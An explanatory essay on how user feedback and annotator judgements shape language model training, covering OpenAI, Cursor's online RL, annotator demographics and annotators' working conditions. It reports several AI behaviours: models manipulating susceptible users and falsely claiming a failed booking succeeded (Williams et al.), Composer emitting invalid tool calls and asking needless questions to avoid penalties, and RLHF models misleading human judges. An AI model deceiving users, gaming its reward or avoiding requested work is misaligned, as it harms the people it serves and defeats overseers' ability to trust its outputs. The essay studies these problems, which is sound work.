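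In late 2025 OpenAI was still trying to learn more from its users. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that a central question was how to optimise for long-term value over short-term satisfaction. In *Shaping Model Behavior in GPT-5.1*, a December 2025 episode of the OpenAI Podcast, Christina Kim, who leads research on post-training, described "user signals research", which includes training reward models on data from ChatGPT use.

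That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from its popularity. One person who had worked on GPT-4o called the resulting increase in daily users a "'wow' bump".

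Independent tests offer some support for Altman's view. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5, released in August 2025, better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The tests don't show whether the new use of feedback caused the improvement, because OpenAI had also changed other parts of its training and safeguards.

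Some people missed the older model, GPT-4o, badly enough that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would permanently retire the model, it said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. Yet in a public question session in October 2025, questions about GPT-4o had outnumbered all others, according to To Vima. Altman said at the session that some users loved the model and that it was harming others in ways they did not want.

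### When only a few users are susceptible

A model can harm a small group while treating everyone else well. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an early experiment. The researchers took a small version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to behave safely, and repeatedly trained it on positive and negative ratings of its answers from simulated users, played by other language models.

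In one setting, users discussed personal problems with the chatbot. Some rewarded it for supporting a harmful wish, while others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful support, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still treating the others properly.

A short calculation explains why so small a group can matter. If the model can tell the two groups apart, its average reward is

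$$0.02\,R_s + 0.98\,R_o$$

where $R_s$ is the average reward from susceptible users and $R_o$ the average from others. The model can raise $R_s$ without lowering $R_o$, so the behaviour that earns the most from susceptible users is the same whether they make up 2% of the population or half of it. A smaller group gives the model fewer chances to discover that behaviour, but it doesn't remove the incentive. Giving each user one vote therefore doesn't solve the problem. The ability to tell groups apart, which can help a model serve people with different needs, also lets it exploit their different weaknesses.

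Susceptibility sometimes depends on what users can check rather than on their personality. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot reported the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Nearly anyone could have rewarded this false answer, because no user could check it before leaving a rating.

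Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data and using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both methods helped in some settings, but filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Adding safety examples improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training.

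The experiment makes susceptible users easier to recognize than they might be in real life. The simulated users came with background descriptions, which implied that the susceptible ones were easily persuaded or overly dependent on the chatbot. A real chatbot would have to infer this from what a person writes, although memory of earlier conversations could help. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

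Susceptible people may also leave more than their share of feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in OpenAI's research with MIT, the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have contributed to their problems, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

### Cursor's training on live use

Programmers' reactions are often easier to interpret than a heart reaction, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. SpaceX has since bought and renamed it, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). Cursor's first system to learn from live use was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or carries on working.

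Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the probability of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Under a simplified version of Cursor's reward, the model does best by showing a suggestion only when the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and whether it could lead to further suggestions.

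The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the amount of coding stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions would have risen by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from showing programmers fewer unwanted suggestions.

Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that Cursor used live data mainly because the person directing the model is hard to simulate. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and tests it for serious regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so a new version can reach users several times a day.

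In live comparisons, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often after the training. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting times by 10.3%. These gains are small but useful, and Cursor achieved them by training on programmers' behaviour, without having to rely on the few who would have clicked a rating button.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved tool calls, the formatted instructions it issues to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so they could never bring a negative reward, and Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

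In the other case, Composer started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalised for code it never wrote. Cursor's staff noticed the rate of edits falling sharply and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. Asking a question is often right when a request is ambiguous, so a blanket penalty on questions would have created a different problem.

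Both hacks relied on the feature that had made Tab's reward work, a score of zero for doing nothing. It taught Tab's model to make no suggestion when it was unsure, which is helpful in a tool that offers suggestions unprompted. But someone who asks Composer to fix a bug wants it fixed, and a zero for avoiding the work can be higher than the expected reward for a real attempt that will probably fail.

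Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also easier to catch, because real users are trying to get work done and will notice it. This was true of the tool calls and the questions, which both left programmers without the code they had asked for. The argument applies less well to faults that a programmer wouldn't notice straight away.

### What a programmer's acceptance leaves out

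Programmers are well-informed stand-ins for the people who use their software. A programmer who accepts an edit to a banking app usually knows what the code is for and can test it, whereas the app's users could not judge the code. Whether the edit remains in the code is better evidence than the initial acceptance, because the programmer has had time to change their mind.

Still, an edit can stay in the code because nobody has looked at it again. Suppose Composer copies a block of code instead of reusing an existing function. The feature works, so the programmer keeps the edit. Months later, a colleague corrects an error in one copy and misses the other. Or the code may fail only for customers whose names contain an accent. These problems affect the colleague and the customers, but their experience did not contribute to the reward when the programmer accepted the edit.

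Cursor's published gains don't show how common such problems are. Neither post reports how easily other programmers could maintain the accepted code or how often it failed in use. Users would send fewer dissatisfied messages and keep more of the model's edits if the code had improved, but also if its faults had become harder to spot.

Cursor could try to trace bug reports, later corrections and reviewers' comments back to the edits that caused them, but this feedback may arrive too late to be useful for training. Composer currently receives feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, and Jackson and colleagues want the training data to come from the version they are training, or one very close to it. They warn that older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. With a new version every five hours, a bug discovered after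 30 days could come from a model 144 versions out of date.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because programmers will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should reveal mistakes that appear only when parts of the code are combined. The reward would still not reflect the experience of a programmer's coworker who has to modify the code a year later, unless Cursor also found a way to learn from much later feedback.

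## Do annotators' backgrounds change what models learn?

Unlike programmers who judge edits to their own code, paid annotators mostly judge answers to other people's questions, and the developer decides whom to hire. A model trained mainly on the judgements of one age group, nationality or religion might suit that group best. For this to happen, people from different groups must label the same answers differently, the reward model must learn the difference, and the finished model must behave differently as a result.

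### Who finds a comment offensive?

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, looked for differences between demographic groups in the United States. They recruited 1,484 people in samples that matched the population by sex, age and race, and published the resulting 45,000 annotations as the POPQUORN dataset. Each participant did one of four tasks: rating how offensive Reddit comments were, rating how polite emails were, rewriting emails more politely, or answering questions about a passage.

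In the offensiveness task, 262 people each rated about 50 comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). After controlling for other traits, Black participants rated the same comments 0.29 points higher than White participants, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.49 points higher than people aged 25 to 29. Men's and women's ratings hardly differed. Pei and Jurgens mostly picked borderline comments because they expected background to matter most for these, so the gaps are probably smaller for ordinary text.

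Groups also differed on questions that had right answers. People with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher than people with only a high school education, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer matched the official one. Black participants scored 0.09 lower than Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens note that such gaps mirror unequal access to education in the United States.

The differences in offensiveness ratings are less certain than they look, because the analysis adjusts for the comment but not for the person, and some people are stricter than others about everything they read. The formula for repeated judgements that applied to Meta's hearts applies here too. If two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.1 after allowing for the comment, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the margins of error grow by a factor of about 2.4. The gap between Black and Asian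 participants would then not be statistically significant, but the gap between the 60-to-64 group and the youngest participants would still be significant.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their results with the scores that earlier raters had given these comments. White participants' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the earlier scores, while Black and Asian participants' correlated at only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens take this as a sign that the earlier raters were mostly White, but the difference in group sizes could also explain the gap. Each comment received about nine ratings, of which perhaps six came from White participants and one from a Black participant, and an average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.29, roughly the level of agreement in this task, going from six raters to one would by itself reduce a correlation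 of 0.66 to about 0.42.

### How much does background predict about one person?

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how much annotators' backgrounds help predict their ratings once the individual annotator is known. They combined five datasets, including POPQUORN's ratings of offensiveness and politeness, for a total of 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people. They then trained Llama 3 to predict each person's rating of a given text, using the same kind of architecture as a reward model. One version received only the text, while others also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

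When the model had seen the annotators in training but not the texts, information about an annotator's background improved its predictions slightly, and the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Giving the model both was not substantially better than giving it the number alone. For annotators the model had not seen in training, background barely improved the predictions.

Background information helped with familiar annotators mainly because it could identify them. The gains were largest for people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so that "Hispanic, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree" identified a single person. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations.

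This result is compatible with POPQUORN's. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by $\delta$ points in their average rating, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of $s$. The share of the variance that group membership explains is

$$\frac{\delta^2/4}{\delta^2/4 + s^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.29$ and $s = 1$, this is about 2%. Orlikowski and colleagues cite similar evidence from Hu and Collier, who found that annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in several datasets. The rest comes from the text, individual taste and noise. Some of that noise comes from people who answer inconsistently, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

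A gap of 0.29 points barely helps predict one person's rating, but hiring more people from the same group won't average it away. The gap would affect a filter that removes every comment rated above 3. It may not affect a chatbot, because a Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from differences between answers. If one group finds every comment 0.29 points more offensive, both groups still put the comments in the same order, and the reward model learns the same thing from either. The gap between groups matters for preference training only if they disagree about which answer is better.

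### Rankings of 21 models

PRISM, the dataset behind the earlier example about South Africa's president, allows a more direct test. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 1,500 participants, 1,396 of whom then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own opening messages, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what makes an answer good. The researchers asked them to hold two conversations about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial.

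Model rankings depended on who was asked. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 participants.

Models' rankings also depended on the topic. A small model called Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in open-ended ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Different people also chose different topics. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, and women asked more about gender than men did. A regional difference in rankings could therefore come partly from what people asked. Kirk and colleagues found that people disagreed about the answers even when their prompts were nearly identical.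 One cluster of such prompts, on whether God exists, included seven religious and seven non-religious participants, but clusters this small can't show whether the disagreement follows religion.

In another analysis, Kirk and colleagues let random groups of participants choose one model for everybody. The population was worse off when 100 American men chose than when a representative group of 100 Americans did. When 100 White Americans chose, the average outcome for the population was better than with the representative group, but people who weren't White did worse, which the average doesn't show. No choice pleased everyone, since even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when Americans saw it beside three others.

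So background does influence labels, but modestly, and differences between individuals are much larger.

### Whose opinions do reward models match?

Two studies from 2025 compared reward models directly with groups of people. One, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), tested seven open reward models with questions from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023), which compared language models' answers with American opinion polls. The data covered 493 questions and 60 groups, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party.

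Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into percentages, so that a high-scoring answer got a large share. The match between a model $M$ and a group $G$ is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1-\frac{W\big(D_M(q),D_G(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

$Q$ is the set of questions, $N$ is the number of possible answers to a question, and $D_M$ and $D_G$ are the model's and the group's shares for each answer. $W$ measures how far one set of shares would have to move along the answer scale to become the other. If a question has four ordered answers, and the model always picks the first while everyone in the group picks the second, $W$ is 1 and the match is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

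How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. But the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between them. The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched. Prompting a reward model to favour a particular group did not overcome these patterns.

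Several models could favour the same groups without having learned anybody's opinions. A reward model that gives all answers similar scores will produce nearly equal shares, which will match whichever group is most evenly divided. This may be the explanation here, since it would be surprising if seven sets of annotators had all come mainly from the American South.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used PRISM participants' ratings instead of polls. They turned each person's ratings into pairs and counted how often a reward model preferred the same answer as the person. The table gives the gap in agreement between the best- and worst-matched groups for nine reward models. For example, if a model agrees with one group 65% of the time and another 57% of the time, the gap is eight percentage points. The last column shows how many models had a p-value below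 0.05 in their test.

| Trait | Gap, in percentage points | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 4 of 9 |

The large gaps for religion may partly reflect chance, because the measure takes the difference between the highest and lowest groups, which grows when a trait has many small groups. With only 100 comparisons, a group's agreement rate has a standard error of about five points, so two small groups could easily differ by ten points by chance. One model's 10.1-point gap for religion wasn't statistically significant, although its smaller 8.4-point gap for ethnicity was.

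Li and colleagues suggest that location, ethnicity and religion matter most because companies hire many annotators in a few regions with good English and low wages. They could not test this because they had no data on the annotators' backgrounds. Their evidence suggests that the preference data matters, since two reward models built on the same Mistral base model had quite different gaps (8.1 and 5.1 points for location). But preference datasets also differ in their prompts and candidate answers. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so a reward model may agree less with one group because that group's questions were harder to judge.

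### From forty contractors to separate models for each group

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, showed how much a few annotators could change a model. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the contractors did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them.

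The labels reflected more than the contractors' own tastes, however. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a chat room, and generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If such a filter works well, two contractors from different backgrounds will give similar labels, and the model will learn the researchers' standards from both.

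Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 study examined finished models rather than annotators. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) says the study showed that models' answers to opinion surveys correlated with the profile of people over-represented in web text. Orlikowski and colleagues mention its finding that chat-tuned models, when prompted to answer as a member of a group, put most of their probability on a single answer, which hides disagreement within the group. This fits how optimisation turns a modest majority in the ratings into near-certainty in the output.

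More recent work trains separate models on different people's feedback. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers from a shared pool of 1,761 about gender-related topics, judging qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. In an analysis that did adjust for the individual rater, men gave lower toxicity ratings than women. Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals, and Black participants gave higher ones than White participants. The gap between men and women contrasts with POPQUORN's results, perhaps because these answers were about gender.

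Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's. The table compares this effect with those of some technical choices. For scale, training on everyone's ratings reduced the toxicity score by 0.242.

| Choice | Further reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
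| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of a two-point one | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of the majority's | 0.084 |
| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

Who rated the answers mattered about as much as the rating scale, and less than how the researchers handled disagreement. But the last row exaggerates the value of disagreement. Raters disagreed on about 85% of answers, so keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the data.

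Models also scored higher for emotional awareness when trained on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, and from White rather than Black participants. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned these scores. It agreed with expert judgements 85% of the time, but the groups themselves disagreed about emotional awareness. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might therefore do better by their standards and still get a lower score. The scores are good evidence that the models differed, but they only weakly indicate which model was better for each group.

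Group membership also may not have caused the difference. Any two sets of raters will produce slightly different models, and the main experiments did not compare models trained on random halves of the raters. The effects were consistent across seven models, but all seven learned from the same people, so a few unusual raters among the 138 Black participants could have affected every model.

### Do national traits pass through neutral conversations?

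A small experiment described on an online forum tested whether annotators' national traits could reach a model through conversations unrelated to national opinions. The experimenters took about 600 preference pairs from PRISM participants in each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), using only conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversy. They trained a separate copy of a very small Qwen model on each country's preferences, then compared the four models' answers to international opinion surveys with the answers of people in each country.

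The study found no reliable transfer of opinions from annotators to models. All four models were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion. The American and British models matched opinion in their own countries slightly better than the other models did, and the Chilean and Mexican models slightly worse. The confidence intervals for these differences all included zero.

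The two models differed slightly in style. The American model's output had more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model's had more questions. These were three of 22 features, and if the features were independent, chance alone would produce three or more such differences about 10% of the time. A classifier using style to distinguish the two models was right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The models had only half a billion parameters and the experiment used few preference pairs, so it could easily have missed a real effect and is only weak evidence that none exists.

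Deliberately adapting models to a country doesn't reliably work either. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), fine-tuning for German culture brought models closer to the survey answers of demographic subgroups in 42.5% of comparisons and moved them further away in 49.7%. The figures for Mexican culture were similar.

Models learn some widely shared tastes more easily from preference training. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on people's preferences wrote longer answers, which people tended to rate more highly. When almost everyone rewards longer answers, the developer's choice of annotators has little effect on how long the model's answers are.

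Fine-tuning may also change how well a model can represent people who did not train it. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared 11 models before and after instruction-tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Before tuning, telling a model to judge as a member of a group moved its ratings towards that group's, whichever group it was. After tuning, the same prompt moved ratings away from those of some minority groups, mainly when the model was judging offensiveness. The result traces the problem to instruction-tuning, but doesn't show that the backgrounds of the people who supplied the data caused it.

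### Other reasons a model might share a group's opinions

If a model's answers closely match the opinions of young, educated Americans, and most of its annotators belonged to that group, the match may come from the annotators' feedback, from the text the model was trained on earlier, or from both.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, showed how lasting this earlier influence can be. They trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and had them score single-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models based on Llama favoured words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference can't come from the annotators, because both sets of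 models learned from the same judgements.

The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and that did not close a similar gap between Qwen and the other two. This could help explain why 600 pairs per country changed so little in the forum experiment.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) also links models' opinions to their training text. It reports a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in the training data and those the models expressed. With only eight policy issues, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.98.

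Bladon and Bent reached a different conclusion about bias between countries. They compared seven models before and after post-training, which is all the training after a model has learned to predict text. Each model read about disputes between two countries and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China. Afterwards it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developer's home country, although only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

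Bladon and Bent's experiment identifies a stage of training, not the people responsible, although they blame "the humans" in their title. Post-training includes example answers, written policies and often text from other models, as well as annotators' choices. A company could tell annotators of any nationality how to handle questions about China. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the earlier models may have had preferences that multiple-choice questions did not reveal.

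Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, repeatedly tested Llama and Qwen models during each stage of post-training with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers set most of the models' stances, often very early. One Llama model became much more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, whose answers came from OpenAI's models, but more supportive after training on another dataset, Alpaca. Later preference training usually changed these stances much less.

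Bhatia and colleagues explain this by noting that the preferred and rejected answers in standard preference datasets usually take much the same position. An annotator who opposes immigration and one who supports it could then both pick the clearer of two neutral answers, and the data would not reflect their opinions. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two answers took different positions, preference training could change the model's values. The choice of prompts and candidate answers therefore limits what annotators of any background can teach a model.

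Written instructions can also change what a reward model learns, as they did in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A developer who hired different annotators and rewrote the instructions at the same time could not tell which change altered the model.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A researcher could recruit two groups, such as people under 30 and people over 60, and have everyone compare the same pairs of answers to the same prompts. The answers in each pair should differ in ways the groups might care about, such as tone or political position. Half of each group, chosen at random, would receive detailed instructions and the other half almost none. The researcher would train a separate model on each set of judgements, with equal numbers of people and comparisons, and repeat the training from at least two base models.

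New people from both groups would then rate the finished models without knowing which was which. Let $R_{g \to h}$ be the average rating that people in group $h$ give to the model trained by group $g$. The effect of interest is

$$(R_{A \to A} - R_{B \to A}) - (R_{A \to B} - R_{B \to B})$$

If group A gives its own model 70 points and group B's model 66, while group B gives A's model 60 and its own 62, then A's model leads by 4 points with group A and trails by 2 with group B, so the result is 4 − (−2) = 6. A positive number means that, on balance, training on a group's judgements made the model suit that group better. The subtraction cancels out any advantage one model has with both groups and any tendency of one group to rate everything higher.

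The researcher would also need to divide the annotators at random many times and repeat the procedure each time. If random halves often produced an effect of 6, the researcher would have no reason to attribute it to age. Comparing the versions with and without instructions would show how much a developer's rules suppress group differences, and comparing base models would show how much depends on the earlier training.

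Even this experiment could not show why age matters, because researchers cannot assign people an age at random, and the groups would also differ in income and experience with computers. It would still show developers whether hiring from another group would change the model.

No study described here has run the full experiment. Ali and colleagues came closest, with a shared pool of answers, separate models for each group and seven starting models, but they gave everyone the same definitions and used a language model to score the results. Paying their 1,095 participants cost about $6,000, so even a university laboratory should be able to afford to recruit enough people to compare feedback from two groups. Training a model for every random split would cost extra, but using small models would keep that manageable.

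## How do pay, instructions and fatigue shape annotators' judgements?

Two annotators of the same age, nationality and politics may rate an answer differently if one has ten minutes to judge it and the other has five. Most annotators work through vendors, companies that sell training data to AI developers. The vendor usually sets the time limit, grades the work and decides who gets more tasks.

### Five minutes' pay for a ten-minute task

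AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes these conditions in the United States. AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers, including search raters, content writers and people who evaluate chatbots, and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. In the invitation, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, they said the results would support worker organisations. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the survey may overstate how common the problems are.

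The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time without tasks. For 69% of respondents, the employer set an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater at Telus, one of the largest vendors, described checking YouTube videos that could last three hours. The vendor allowed five minutes for each video and paid for five even if the rater took ten.

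A third of respondents said that every week they skipped tasks or passed them on because the time allowed was too short. Doing so is better than guessing, but the hardest tasks may then end up with whoever is most willing to rush.

Unclear instructions make the problem worse. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and 46% said they got tasks they weren't trained for at least several times a week. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who doesn't understand the chemistry in an answer can then reward it only for how well it is written.

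Annotators can also lose access to work suddenly. Nearly a third of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter whose account appeared on Longreads (2026), gained and lost places on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Workers at Mindrift, another platform, told the Pulitzer Center (2025) that they had waited weeks or months for tasks after joining. People in this position have a strong reason to do as much work as they can while it is available.

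### Why guessing can pay better than checking

The survey records what workers say about their jobs and doesn't measure changes in their ratings, but we can still work out what these conditions reward.

Suppose a vendor pays annotators $1.25 to compare two answers, which is five minutes' pay at $15 an hour. One answer contains a doubtful claim. An annotator can choose on a general impression in four minutes, but looking up the claim brings the total to ten.

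| Method | Time | Pay for the task | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose on impression | 4 minutes | $1.25 | $18.75 |
| Check the claim | 10 minutes | $1.25 | $7.50 |

If another task is always waiting, the extra six minutes cost the annotator about $1.88 in lost earnings.

Vendors try to prevent careless work by grading some of it against reference answers or colleagues' choices. Let $q$ be the share of tasks that the vendor grades, $\Delta$ the increase in the chance of matching the expected answer when the annotator checks, and $F$ the cost of a mismatch in lost work. Checking pays if

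$$q\,\Delta\,F > 1.88$$

If 5% of tasks are graded and checking raises the chance of a match by 20 percentage points, checking is worthwhile only if a mismatch costs the annotator more than $188. The median survey respondent would lose $435 from a week without work, so a vendor could make checking worthwhile by suspending people for a week after one mismatch. If suspension took three mismatches, each would cost $145 on average, and guessing would pay better.

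Annotators earn nothing extra by checking an answer if it doesn't bring them closer to the expected one. In the earlier example of a smoothly written answer that gave the wrong dose of a medicine, 63% of raters chose the wrong answer. An annotator who looks up the dose and chooses correctly will agree with a randomly chosen colleague only 37% of the time. If the vendor grades by agreement, $\Delta$ is negative, and this annotator gets a worse score as well as lower hourly pay. Annotators then earn the most by quickly predicting what others will choose.

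A business expert who used to work for Outlier, a Scale AI platform, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down one of the expert's responses. The expert said managers preferred workers to raise their average score by completing more tasks rather than by appealing.

Checking whether annotators agree still catches people who click at random, and on easy questions most annotators will be right. Scoring them against reference answers can also reward accuracy if someone has verified those answers.

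The effect of fatigue depends on how tired annotators choose. Suppose rested annotators pick the correct answer 70% of the time, and half of all judgements come from tired annotators. If tired annotators choose at random, the correct answer still wins 60% of comparisons, and collecting more ratings will make its lead clearer. But if they usually pick the longer answer, and the longer answer is wrong, they may choose correctly only 20% of the time. The correct answer then wins 45% of comparisons, and collecting more ratings of the same kind won't fix the error.

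### Length, confidence and polish

Annotators can see an answer's length and tone at a glance, but may need several minutes to find a factual error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write answers that varied in assertiveness. Crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers. The researchers also found that people's overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

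In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's work was correct. The models either answered questions about long passages or wrote computer programs. RLHF made them more convincing but no better at the tasks. After RLHF, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the judges had written for them.

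These experiments used older models, and developers can now check many programs automatically. But the time limits were similar to those in annotation work, and answers about contracts or medical symptoms still can't be checked automatically.

More recent evidence, such as *PRISM-X*, suggests that people still prefer longer answers. This preference can be reasonable, because a longer answer may contain something useful that the shorter one leaves out. It becomes a bias when annotators choose an answer that is longer only because of padding, or when they prefer a long answer because they haven't had time to find its flaws.

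### Ratings without an opinion behind them

More time won't help an annotator who has no opinion about the answer. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same survey question months apart, which suggested that they had no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF can have the same problem, especially when annotators make judgements about values.

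One group of researchers divides annotators' responses into four types. To see which types occur in practice, they searched the PRISM dataset and found 44 cases where one person had rated the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Type of response | Example of one person's ratings | Cases | Suggested treatment |
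|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: a view formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask a better question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact: a result of confusion or a faulty task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
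| Genuine preference: a real attitude, possibly still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most of PRISM is non-attitudes. The categories also depend on the judgement of the researchers, who labelled all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because they thought nobody could have a real preference about them. But PRISM participants compared several answers to their opening message, so someone might score a plain greeting highly when it is the best of the four answers and lower when it appears beside a friendlier one.

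Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of the pairs with similar prompts. This figure probably overstates how inconsistent participants were, because the researchers matched pairs by prompt and many of the answers seem to have been different. A participant who scores two different answers 80 and 50 is doing what the study asked.

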